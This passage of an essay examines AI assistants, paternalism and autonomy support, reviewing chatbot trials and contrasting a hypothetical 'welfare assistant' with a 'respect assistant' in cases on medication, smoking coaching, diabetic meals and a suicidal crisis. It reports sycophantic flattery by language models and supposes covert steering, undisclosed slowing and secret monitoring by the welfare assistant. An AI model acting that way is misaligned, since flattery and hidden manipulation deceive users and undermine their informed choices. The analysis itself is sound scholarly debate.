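People who followed the advice gained more wellbeing than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The most likely explanation is that people who try suggestions already differ from people who don't, for example in being more ready to make changes.

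### Flattery and familiarity

An assistant can also make people feel supported while serving them badly. In experiments described in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic advice, which flatters users or takes their side, can make people less inclined to act considerately towards the other person in a conflict. In related work, they found that language models give more sycophantic advice than people do.

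Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister, and the assistant tells her that she is right and has been very patient. She will probably feel understood, and might give the assistant a 7 for understanding her view on the health-care questionnaire, but she may be less likely to ring her sister. Self-determination theorists can fairly reply that flattery isn't autonomy support, but both might score well on the questionnaire. The evidence is also limited, because intending to ring isn't the same as ringing, and some of the harm falls on the sister rather than the woman.

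Luettgau and colleagues found no link between an assistant's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they later examined the components of sycophancy separately, flattery and seeking the user's approval were both associated with following advice more often. They had not planned this analysis or varied flattery at random, so the result only justifies further study.

Akbulut and other researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 participants ask an AI assistant for advice about relationships, such as how to set boundaries, in five daily conversations. One version of the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations, another received summaries of them, and a third received a summary of a long questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand. Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the assistant, thought it more competent, and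 said they were more willing to take its advice.

On the first day, people were less receptive to both of the personalised versions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that already seems to know about someone can feel intrusive. That may be true of the version with the questionnaire, but the version with a memory had nothing stored yet. Both versions were instructed to tailor their replies, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain the difference. The result doesn't directly contradict the small benefit of personal details in the British trial, where people were asked weeks later what they had done rather than how receptive they felt at the time.

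After five days, participants were more comfortable asking an AI chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. The group without personalisation and the group whose assistant had a memory had also become less comfortable asking people than they were at the start, but the questionnaire group had not. Everyone used an assistant, so some of the change could have come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

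If the change is real, it matters for the welfare premise, because relatedness is a need alongside autonomy in self-determination theory. An assistant could leave every decision to the woman with the tablets, listen to her patiently, and still harm her if she gradually stopped talking to her doctor and friends.

### A chatbot that uses motivational interviewing

Some designers have built chatbots around motivational interviewing, a counselling method that overlaps with autonomy support. According to *Technology-Delivered Adaptations of Motivational Interviewing*, counsellors listen and reflect back what they hear, point out the patient's strengths, and stress that the decision is hers. They ask questions that lead her to state her own reasons for changing, which they call change talk. *Engaging Users in the Behavior Change Process With Digitalized Motivational Interviewing* explains that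 researchers have proposed self-determination theory as the method's theoretical basis because the two share core principles.

The method is also a way of steering people. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* contrasts change talk with sustain talk, in which people defend carrying on as they are. A man who hardly exercises might say that he wants to keep up with his grandchildren (change talk) or that he is too tired after work (sustain talk). In theory, he is more likely to change if the counsellor draws out more change talk and less sustain talk. A counsellor who wanted to keep the woman on her tablets might therefore spend longer on her fear of a stroke than on her tiredness. This is close to frank advice if he tells her what he recommends and why he is asking, but if he presents himself as neutral, he is managing her choice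 while telling her that it is hers.

*Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026) reports a trial in Hong Kong with 627 adults aged 45 to 75 who had, or were at risk of, high blood pressure or diabetes. The researchers randomly assigned them to usual care or to usual care plus an automated chatbot for 12 weeks. BiotechHunter's summary of the trial's registration, *Health in Mobile for Community-dwelling Individuals With Chronic Diseases*, describes an app that used short conversations with health messages and questions for reflection, and that drew on basic psychological needs theory, a part of self-determination theory.

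After 12 weeks, the chatbot group was more active than the usual-care group by 576 MET-minutes a week. One MET-minute is the energy a person uses in a minute of rest. The questionnaire that the researchers planned to use conventionally counts walking as 3.3 METs, so the gain is equivalent to

576 / 3.3 ≈ 175 minutes of walking a week

or about 25 minutes a day. The chatbot group also ate an extra portion of fruit or vegetables roughly every four days. Among participants with high blood pressure, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) improved by about 5 mmHg relative to usual care. The researchers report that the effects lasted until a nine-month follow-up.

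These are encouraging results for a cheap automated programme, but the trial has several weaknesses:

- Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and they reported their own exercise.
- The main analysis covers 460 of the 627 participants, so more than a quarter are missing.
- The blood pressure result comes from an exploratory analysis of a subgroup.
- The researchers registered the trial in late June 2023, nearly three months after it began, which makes registration a weaker safeguard against choosing the most favourable outcomes.

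As in most of the trials with human counsellors, the comparison with usual care can't show whether support works better than firm orders. MedPath's *Health in Mobile*, another copy of the registration, lists autonomous and controlled motivation, life satisfaction and depression among the planned outcomes. These outcomes would test the theory more directly, but the published abstract gives no results for them.

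### Optional plans and polite wording

*Supporting Autonomous Motivation for Physical Activity With Chatbots During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wlasak, Zwanenburg and Paton, 2023) reports a trial that directly varied one element of autonomy support. The researchers recruited people in New Zealand who struggled to exercise enough and randomly assigned each to one of 12 versions of a simple chatbot; 102 people completed the three-week study. A third of the versions led people through planning a walk, a third asked whether they wanted to plan one, and a third left planning out. The theory predicts that people would find optional planning more supportive than compulsory planning, but the researchers detected no difference between the two in how supported people felt, how well the chatbot met their needs, or how autonomous their motivation was.

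The study could easily have missed a real difference. With about 34 people in each planning group, a difference reaches significance only if it is larger than about

1.96 × √(2 / 34) ≈ 0.48 standard deviations

Compulsory planning was also hardly coercive. When the chatbot asked when they would walk, some participants typed "anytime" or "not sure".

Across all 12 versions, autonomous motivation rose by 0.54 standard deviations, and the median number of weekly steps rose from 23,430 to 30,916. Every participant had a chatbot and a tracking app, so the increase could have come from either one, or from joining a study about walking. In the third week, people with more autonomous motivation were no more active than others, while people with more confidence were slightly more active. In the pooled surveys of patients, too, competence predicted health better than autonomous motivation did.

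In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) compared three styles of chatbot advice. They asked 158 people to imagine situations such as being about to eat a large pizza against dietary advice. A direct chatbot told them they should not eat it and named healthier food. A polite one might say that it respected their choice and ask whether they had considered something lighter. A third let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself. The direct chatbot made people angrier, seemed more of a threat to their freedom, and left them less inclined to follow the advice. The polite one was generally the most persuasive, but people found it dull.

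Self-determination theorists would expect this result, and random assignment makes it good evidence about first reactions. But some of the polite messages also gave a reason, so politeness may not explain the whole effect. Participants had no real pizza to give up, and the study ended before they could get used to either style.

People's reactions to encouragement can also differ from its effect on their behaviour. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Rea and colleagues of robots that encouraged people to exercise. People found the polite robots friendly, though sometimes insincere, but they exercised harder with the impolite ones, which made them feel more competitive. The study suggests that people may resent pressure, or at least enjoy it less, and still do more because of it, but a short burst of exercise is a poor guide to whether someone will still be exercising next year.

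Two other studies show why designers should test the parts of a supportive assistant separately. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026), 543 people each set a personal goal with one of five chatbots. Step-by-step guidance and feedback led to better goals and plans, but did not make people more committed to their goals or more inclined to act on their plans. In *Effectiveness of a Hybrid Community-Based Heart-Healthy Lifestyle Intervention*, adding four sessions of motivational interviewing to a health app brought no overall advantage. The researchers suggest that four sessions may have been too few, and point out that everyone had the same preset goals. Telling people they are in charge may achieve little if they can't change their goals.

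### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a supportive assistant with a controlling one for long enough to test whether supporting autonomy makes people better off. An assistant would suit such a test because researchers can have it give thousands of people the same medical facts and vary only its manner. In the earlier smoking trial, by contrast, each of 27 doctors had to switch between a supportive and a controlling manner.

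The participants could be adults who have capacity, take tablets for high blood pressure and are thinking of stopping because of side effects. In every group, the decision about the tablets would stay with the participant and her doctor. The assistant would help with a plan that covers when she measures her blood pressure, how often she gets reminders, and whether the assistant may return to a subject she has asked it to drop. Researchers would vary its manner and who controls this plan:

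| | The participant controls the plan | The assistant controls the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive manner | It asks what matters to her, explains its advice and does what she decides | It asks and explains in the same way, but keeps to its own plan |
| Controlling manner | It says "must" and appeals to guilt, but does what she decides | It says "must", appeals to guilt and keeps to its own plan |

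A fifth group would get the same facts in a leaflet, to show whether any of the assistants is better than ordinary information. The top right cell is the best test of the sameness premise. If people there feel as free and do as well as people in the top left, a kind manner can replace real control with no detectable loss. If they do worse, real control has benefits that a kind manner can't provide.

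Ethics would limit how much pressure the assistant could apply. It should not lie, frighten people or discourage anyone from seeing a doctor, and participants should be able to switch it off. They would also have to know before joining that some versions push harder than others and may not do as they ask. The people who most dislike being managed would therefore probably stay away, and the trial would provide little evidence about severe pressure. Because participants would have consented, even the most controlling version would not be paternalistic in the sense used so far. The trial could measure what control does to people, but not whether imposing it on someone who hadn't agreed would wrong them.

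Researchers would need to measure felt and real control separately. Participants could complete the health-care questionnaire and say how much pressure they felt. To measure real control, researchers could count how many of each participant's decisions the assistant carried out, and how often it returned to a subject she had closed. A doctor who didn't know which version of the assistant a participant had used could check whether it had mentioned every suitable alternative drug. At the end, researchers would tell each participant how her version had worked and ask whether she still stood by what she had done. This would identify people like the nursing-home resident who might have been furious to learn what the manager had hidden.

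The main outcomes would be wellbeing and blood pressure, which home monitors can transmit automatically. Staying on the tablets should not count as success in itself, because someone who switches drugs, or who weighs the risk and stops with her doctor's knowledge, may have been well served. The motive questionnaire would need new statements about reasons for stopping. Researchers should also ask whether participants still talk to their doctors and friends about their health. To test Mill's claim that judgment, like muscle, improves with use, they could give everyone an unfamiliar health decision to make without the assistant and see who handles it best.

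Participants might use the assistant for three months, then be checked six and twelve months after they stop. These checks would show whether the effects of support last longer than those of pressure. Even a year would be too short to count strokes reliably, so the trial would have to measure blood pressure instead.

The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each side of a comparison needs about

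16 / d²

participants. If the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.1, comparing the two manners takes 1,600 people on each side, or 3,200 across the four assistant groups. Finding out whether the effect of manner depends on who controls the plan takes four times as many for an effect of the same size, because researchers have to compare one difference with another. That makes 12,800 people, or about 17,000 if a quarter drop out, plus the leaflet group.

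Researchers could also use a trial of that size to look for exceptions to the general rule. They could use half the data to predict who does better with the controlling assistant, based on participants' messages in the first week, and then test the prediction on the other half. If the prediction held up, someone who cared only about welfare would have a reason to let the assistant pressure those people.

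## Four requests that test an AI assistant

A developer with such predictions could build a welfare assistant, which always gives the reply it estimates will leave the user best off in the long run. Another developer could build a respect assistant, which advises people frankly but leaves their own decisions to them, and never hides anything to influence what they decide. Suppose the two assistants have the same medical knowledge and predict people's behaviour equally well. If the convergence argument is right, they should act the same way whatever people ask for.

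Today's assistants mostly follow neither principle. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that developers train language models partly by asking people which of several replies they prefer and then making similar replies more likely. This works well for computer code, because people can check at once whether it runs, but less well for advice about a marriage or an illness, where the reply people like best may not be the one that helps them. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether to turn it on and could overrule its advice, so the proposal is an attempt to combine the two assistants.

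A machine may not be able to respect anyone. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) argues that the relevant kind of respect requires each party to recognise the other's moral authority, which chatbots can't do. It adds that people who treat chatbots as if they could do this are failing to respect themselves. That seems too harsh on someone who says "please" to a chatbot out of habit. But if the rest of the argument is right, any respect in these examples comes from the people who design and run the assistant, and a user whose decision the assistant overrides has a complaint against those people.

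### Stopping a drug against advice

The woman with the blood-pressure tablets has now seen her doctor, who advised her to keep taking them. She has the capacity to make this decision, has thought about the advice, and is going to stop anyway. She asks the assistant to cancel her daily reminder and help her write to the doctor.

The respect assistant tells her briefly that it agrees with the doctor. It repeats the warning about stopping suddenly, and adds that the doctor or a pharmacist can tell her whether to reduce the dose gradually. Then it drafts the message and cancels the reminder. It might also offer to help her track her blood pressure at home, so she would know if it rose.

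Designers have already written chatbot replies for conversations like this. *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* describes an experiment with Belgian adults in which the chatbot's stock answers included the statement that getting vaccinated "remains entirely your own choice". The chatbot also suggested that people list the considerations that mattered to them. Such a list could help the woman explain her decision to her doctor. But the assistant misleads her if it tells her the choice is hers and the reminder still goes off the next morning.

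The welfare assistant would probably do the same as the respect assistant. If it argued with her or left the reminder on, she might stop the tablets suddenly and not tell the doctor, which is worse for her than stopping with the doctor's knowledge. This prediction is sensible but has little evidence behind it, because hardly any trials compare support with real pressure.

The two assistants would act differently if the prediction changed. If the welfare assistant concluded from three years of messages that one frightening paragraph would keep this woman on her tablets for a decade, with little resentment, it would send the paragraph. The psychological evidence suggests that the two assistants would act more alike for most people in her position, but it can't guarantee that the welfare assistant will cancel her reminder.

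### Asking to be pushed hard

A 38-year-old man has tried to quit smoking four times. He tells the assistant to be merciless for the next six weeks. He wants it to accept no excuses, bring up his father's lung cancer whenever he wavers, and call him weak if he gives in.

The respect assistant can push him hard without being paternalistic, because he has asked it to. Anderson and colleagues would let people choose between a concierge that carries out instructions, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them. This man wants the coach. In *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, Calvo, Peters, Ryan and colleagues (2020) apply self-determination theory's idea of willing dependence to technology. On their account, a man who spends six weeks relying on a chatbot for willpower may be acting quite autonomously.

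The welfare assistant may be the gentler of the two. If it accepts what self-determination theorists say about guilt, it will expect the insults to fail, or to leave him miserable even if he quits. So it will give him patient support instead, overruling a competent adult's choice of help for his own good. Strong evidence for autonomy support would widen the gap between the two assistants in this case, because it would give the welfare assistant a better reason to refuse his request.

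The respect assistant should tell him about the same evidence and offer to be strict without insulting him. It doesn't have to do everything he asks. A human coach can decline to call a client weak, and a company can decide that its assistant won't either, as long as the assistant says so openly and doesn't pretend to follow his instructions.

People may come to resent pressure that they chose. Calvo and colleagues describe a study by Kerner and Goodyear (2017) of people who wore fitness trackers for eight weeks. Their autonomous motivation and the satisfaction of their psychological needs both fell. Focus groups suggested that the trackers had motivated people briefly, through competition, guilt and internal pressure. Some of the decline may have been the novelty wearing off, but the study supports Calvo and colleagues' advice to assess a technology at several levels, since someone can choose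 a tracker freely, find it easy to use, and still end up feeling less free about exercise or life in general. The respect assistant should therefore ask the man after a week or two whether he still wants to be pushed.

A harder moment comes when he types at midnight, "Forget it. I'm going out for cigarettes. Leave me alone." Erkan Başar, a computer scientist who builds chatbots that use motivational interviewing, says in Radboud University's *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking* that a chatbot could be most useful at such moments, because no counsellor is available at that hour. He recommends against using general-purpose assistants for this, partly because companies design them to keep people engaged. *Autonomy-supporting chatbots* (2026), which he wrote with three colleagues, is about chatbots that endorse volitional behaviour change, meaning change that people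 choose themselves.

The man has chosen to quit, but he has also just told the assistant to stop. His situation resembles that of the woman with bipolar disorder who asks her doctors in advance to overrule her, except that a craving for a cigarette doesn't normally remove his capacity to decide. The respect assistant could have prepared for this on the first day by agreeing with him that it would ignore excuses but stop whenever he typed "end coaching". The welfare assistant would treat those words only as more evidence about what would help him, and might conclude that he will be grateful in the morning if it carries on.

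The assistants could also disagree about how the coaching should end. Alberts, in *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, draws on self-determination theory to argue that such tools should help people learn to manage without them. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, raise a similar concern about how AI systems that support decisions affect people's capacity to govern their own actions within a particular area of skill. Both assistants have reason to want the man to be able to refuse a cigarette without consulting his phone. But if he would rather keep his coach for years, the respect assistant tells him the drawbacks and lets him keep it, while the welfare assistant may try to wean him off it by answering more slowly without telling him why.

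### Steering that works only in secret

A 52-year-old man with type 2 diabetes is sick of hearing about it. Whenever his wife or the nurse suggests a healthy meal, he orders a pizza. He asks the assistant for five good dinners for the week. If the assistant put the grilled fish and the lentil curry first, described them temptingly and left out his usual favourites, he would eat well and enjoy it, but he would order a pizza instead if it told him what it was doing.

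The welfare assistant steers him without telling him. The respect assistant also has to leave some dinners out, because a list of every possible dinner would be too long to use. Calvo and colleagues make the same point about video recommendations, which have to select from far more videos than anyone could watch. So the respect assistant asks him once whether to take his blood sugar into account. If he says no, it chooses dinners for their taste.

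Self-determination theorists would expect most people to do better with the open question. Even if they are right about the average, some people may be like this man. To see how many there could be, take some invented numbers, and let "control" cover secret steering as well as open pressure. Suppose that support leaves people 0.3 standard deviations better off than control on average, and that the effect varies from person to person, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. A person does better under control if the effect for him is below zero, so the share of such people is

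Φ(−0.3 / 0.4) = Φ(−0.75) ≈ 23%

If the assistant has no idea who these people are, it should support everybody, even if welfare is all that matters. Once it can make useful predictions, the welfare assistant will control anyone for whom it predicts an effect below zero. If its predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects and are right on average, the share of people it controls is

Φ(−0.3 / (0.4 × r))

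| Correlation between predicted and true effects | Share of users the welfare assistant controls | Their average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | None |
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.23 |

At a correlation of 0.5, about four in ten of the people controlled under this policy would have done better with support. The policy still does more good than harm, because the others gain more than these people lose. The respect assistant doesn't control anybody against their wishes, no matter how well it predicts. Better prediction therefore weakens the convergence argument, even though support remains better on average by the same amount.

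These figures depend heavily on the invented spread. With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.4, only 7% of people would do better under control, and with 0.1 hardly anyone would. The true spread is unknown. In the pooled health trials, the estimated spread of effects on behaviour was about 0.4, but that was variation between studies, not between people. One study might show a larger effect than another because its counsellors were better trained, even if everyone within each study benefited equally.

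An ordinary trial can't measure the spread directly, because each person gets only one treatment and nobody knows how they would have done with the other. Researchers could learn more by having an assistant switch between the two manners every few weeks with the same person, several times. There is some reason to expect people to differ. *What Constitutes Experiences of Autonomy in Digital Technology Use?* (2026), a review based on self-determination theory, reports that digital technology can either satisfy or frustrate people's need for autonomy, with different effects on their wellbeing, though some of this difference may be between technologies rather than people. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on robots, recommends looking beyond demographics for the traits that make people respond differently, and running longer studies outside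 the laboratory.

Calvo and colleagues would not count secret steering as autonomy support. Their working definition of autonomy for technology users requires a feeling of willingness and the absence of pressure and deception. They say a YouTube viewer who doesn't know how recommendations have filtered what he sees will probably feel highly autonomous, but that the misrepresentation may still violate his autonomy. The same is true of the man with the dinners. But adding honesty to the definition doesn't show that the secret makes him worse off, any more than it did for the nursing-home resident whose manager steered her.

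Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *Positive Alignment* between guidance that people authorise and goals that someone else sets for them. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and others at OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them, but warn that such systems could become paternalistic if they steered people in opaque ways. Because long-term wellbeing is slow to measure, they suggest that developers could instead track immediate changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness. An assistant trained on that measure alone would have no reason to tell the man about the pizzas, because he feels free and capable all week. The researchers also propose checking whether people are learning to do things for themselves. Secret steering would do worse on that test, because the man has learned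 nothing about cooking for his condition.

Anderson and colleagues rely mainly on letting the user overrule the model and requiring it to briefly explain any disagreement. Neither safeguard helps this man, because he can't overrule an omission he doesn't know about and the assistant never openly disagrees with him. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that an interface's defaults, labels and framing can steer people even in a mode they have chosen, and they want someone to audit these. An auditor could send the same request for dinners from two accounts, only one of which mentions diabetes, and compare the lists.

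Advance consent could give the man much of the benefit without deceiving him. On a good day, he might agree that the assistant should favour healthy dinners from now on without mentioning it again. The assistant would be steering him with his permission, and would stop if he asked. This approach wouldn't work for people who would refuse permission, or for whom being asked would spoil the effect.

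A welfarist could still have a good reason to forbid secret steering in those cases. The nursing-home manager misled one resident, but a company runs the same assistant for millions of people, so one leaked set of instructions could make all of them doubt its advice. That would also harm people who had never needed steering. This is a strong argument for any company that expects leaks, but it weakens as a company gets better at keeping secrets. It is strange for the case for honesty to depend on how likely a leak is.

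### Acute distress and doubtful capacity

At two in the morning, a 22-year-old woman writes that her girlfriend has left her. She has been drinking, hasn't slept for two nights and can't see a reason to go on. She asks the assistant to help her write goodbye messages and not to tell her to ring anyone.

Either assistant should decline to write the messages. It should tell her that it is taking her seriously, and ask plainly whether she is thinking of killing herself and whether she is in danger now. It should give her the number for emergency services or a crisis line and urge her to call it, or to ask someone she trusts to come over. If she feels unable to call, it can help her write a two-line message asking a friend to come. It should not try to replace that friend by keeping her talking until morning.

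The welfare assistant does this because she may die. The respect assistant can go against her request because drink, exhaustion and shock have put her capacity to decide in doubt, and soft paternalism allows others to keep her safe until they know whether she has it. Neither reason rests on evidence about motivation. Self-determination theory is more useful for deciding how to reply, such as by acknowledging how bad she feels and explaining why the assistant is giving her a number she asked it to leave out.

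Anderson and colleagues propose a wellbeing mode that would watch for rising distress, lost sleep and growing dependence on the assistant over a whole conversation. The assistant would slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the person wanted a different mode before suggesting outside help more firmly. They cite press reports of people whose delusions deepened over days while a chatbot kept responding enthusiastically, sometimes until their families called the emergency services. These reports don't show how often this happens, but gradual steps suit a problem that builds up slowly. But the young woman needs the number in the first reply, and the assistant shouldn't ask her to choose a mode.

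The assistants could differ over stronger measures. Suppose the company lets its assistant alert the police when it detects an emergency, and that 100 out of 100,000 late-night conversations are real emergencies (the numbers are again invented). A detector that catches 90% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations would produce 90 correct flags and about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 23 would be right. That is enough to justify asking a direct question and giving a phone number, which would do little harm to a person who is merely sad, but not sending officers to her door, which could frighten her and make her less willing to tell anyone the truth next time.

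Her answers to the direct question change the estimated risk. If she says that she intends to kill herself tonight and then stops replying, both assistants have reason to call for help, and the respect assistant should tell her it is doing so unless that would put her in more danger. If she says that she was being dramatic and her sister is on the way, the respect assistant can stop there once it has made sure she has the number. The welfare assistant would compare the expected results, and the Pittsburgh findings on borderline cases give it reason to also be cautious about taking a step that could lead to a hospital stay, based on a few typed lines.

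Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when an AI system may, for the sake of someone's longer-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants. Capacity is part of the answer, because it limits how long the resistance may last. By the weekend the young woman has slept, is sober and is staying with her sister. The respect assistant asks whether she would like to plan for another bad night, including whom it should suggest she contact and which signs it should take seriously. She may say she doesn't want it to look for signs at all. The welfare assistant may predict that she would be safer if it kept checking her messages for signs without telling her.
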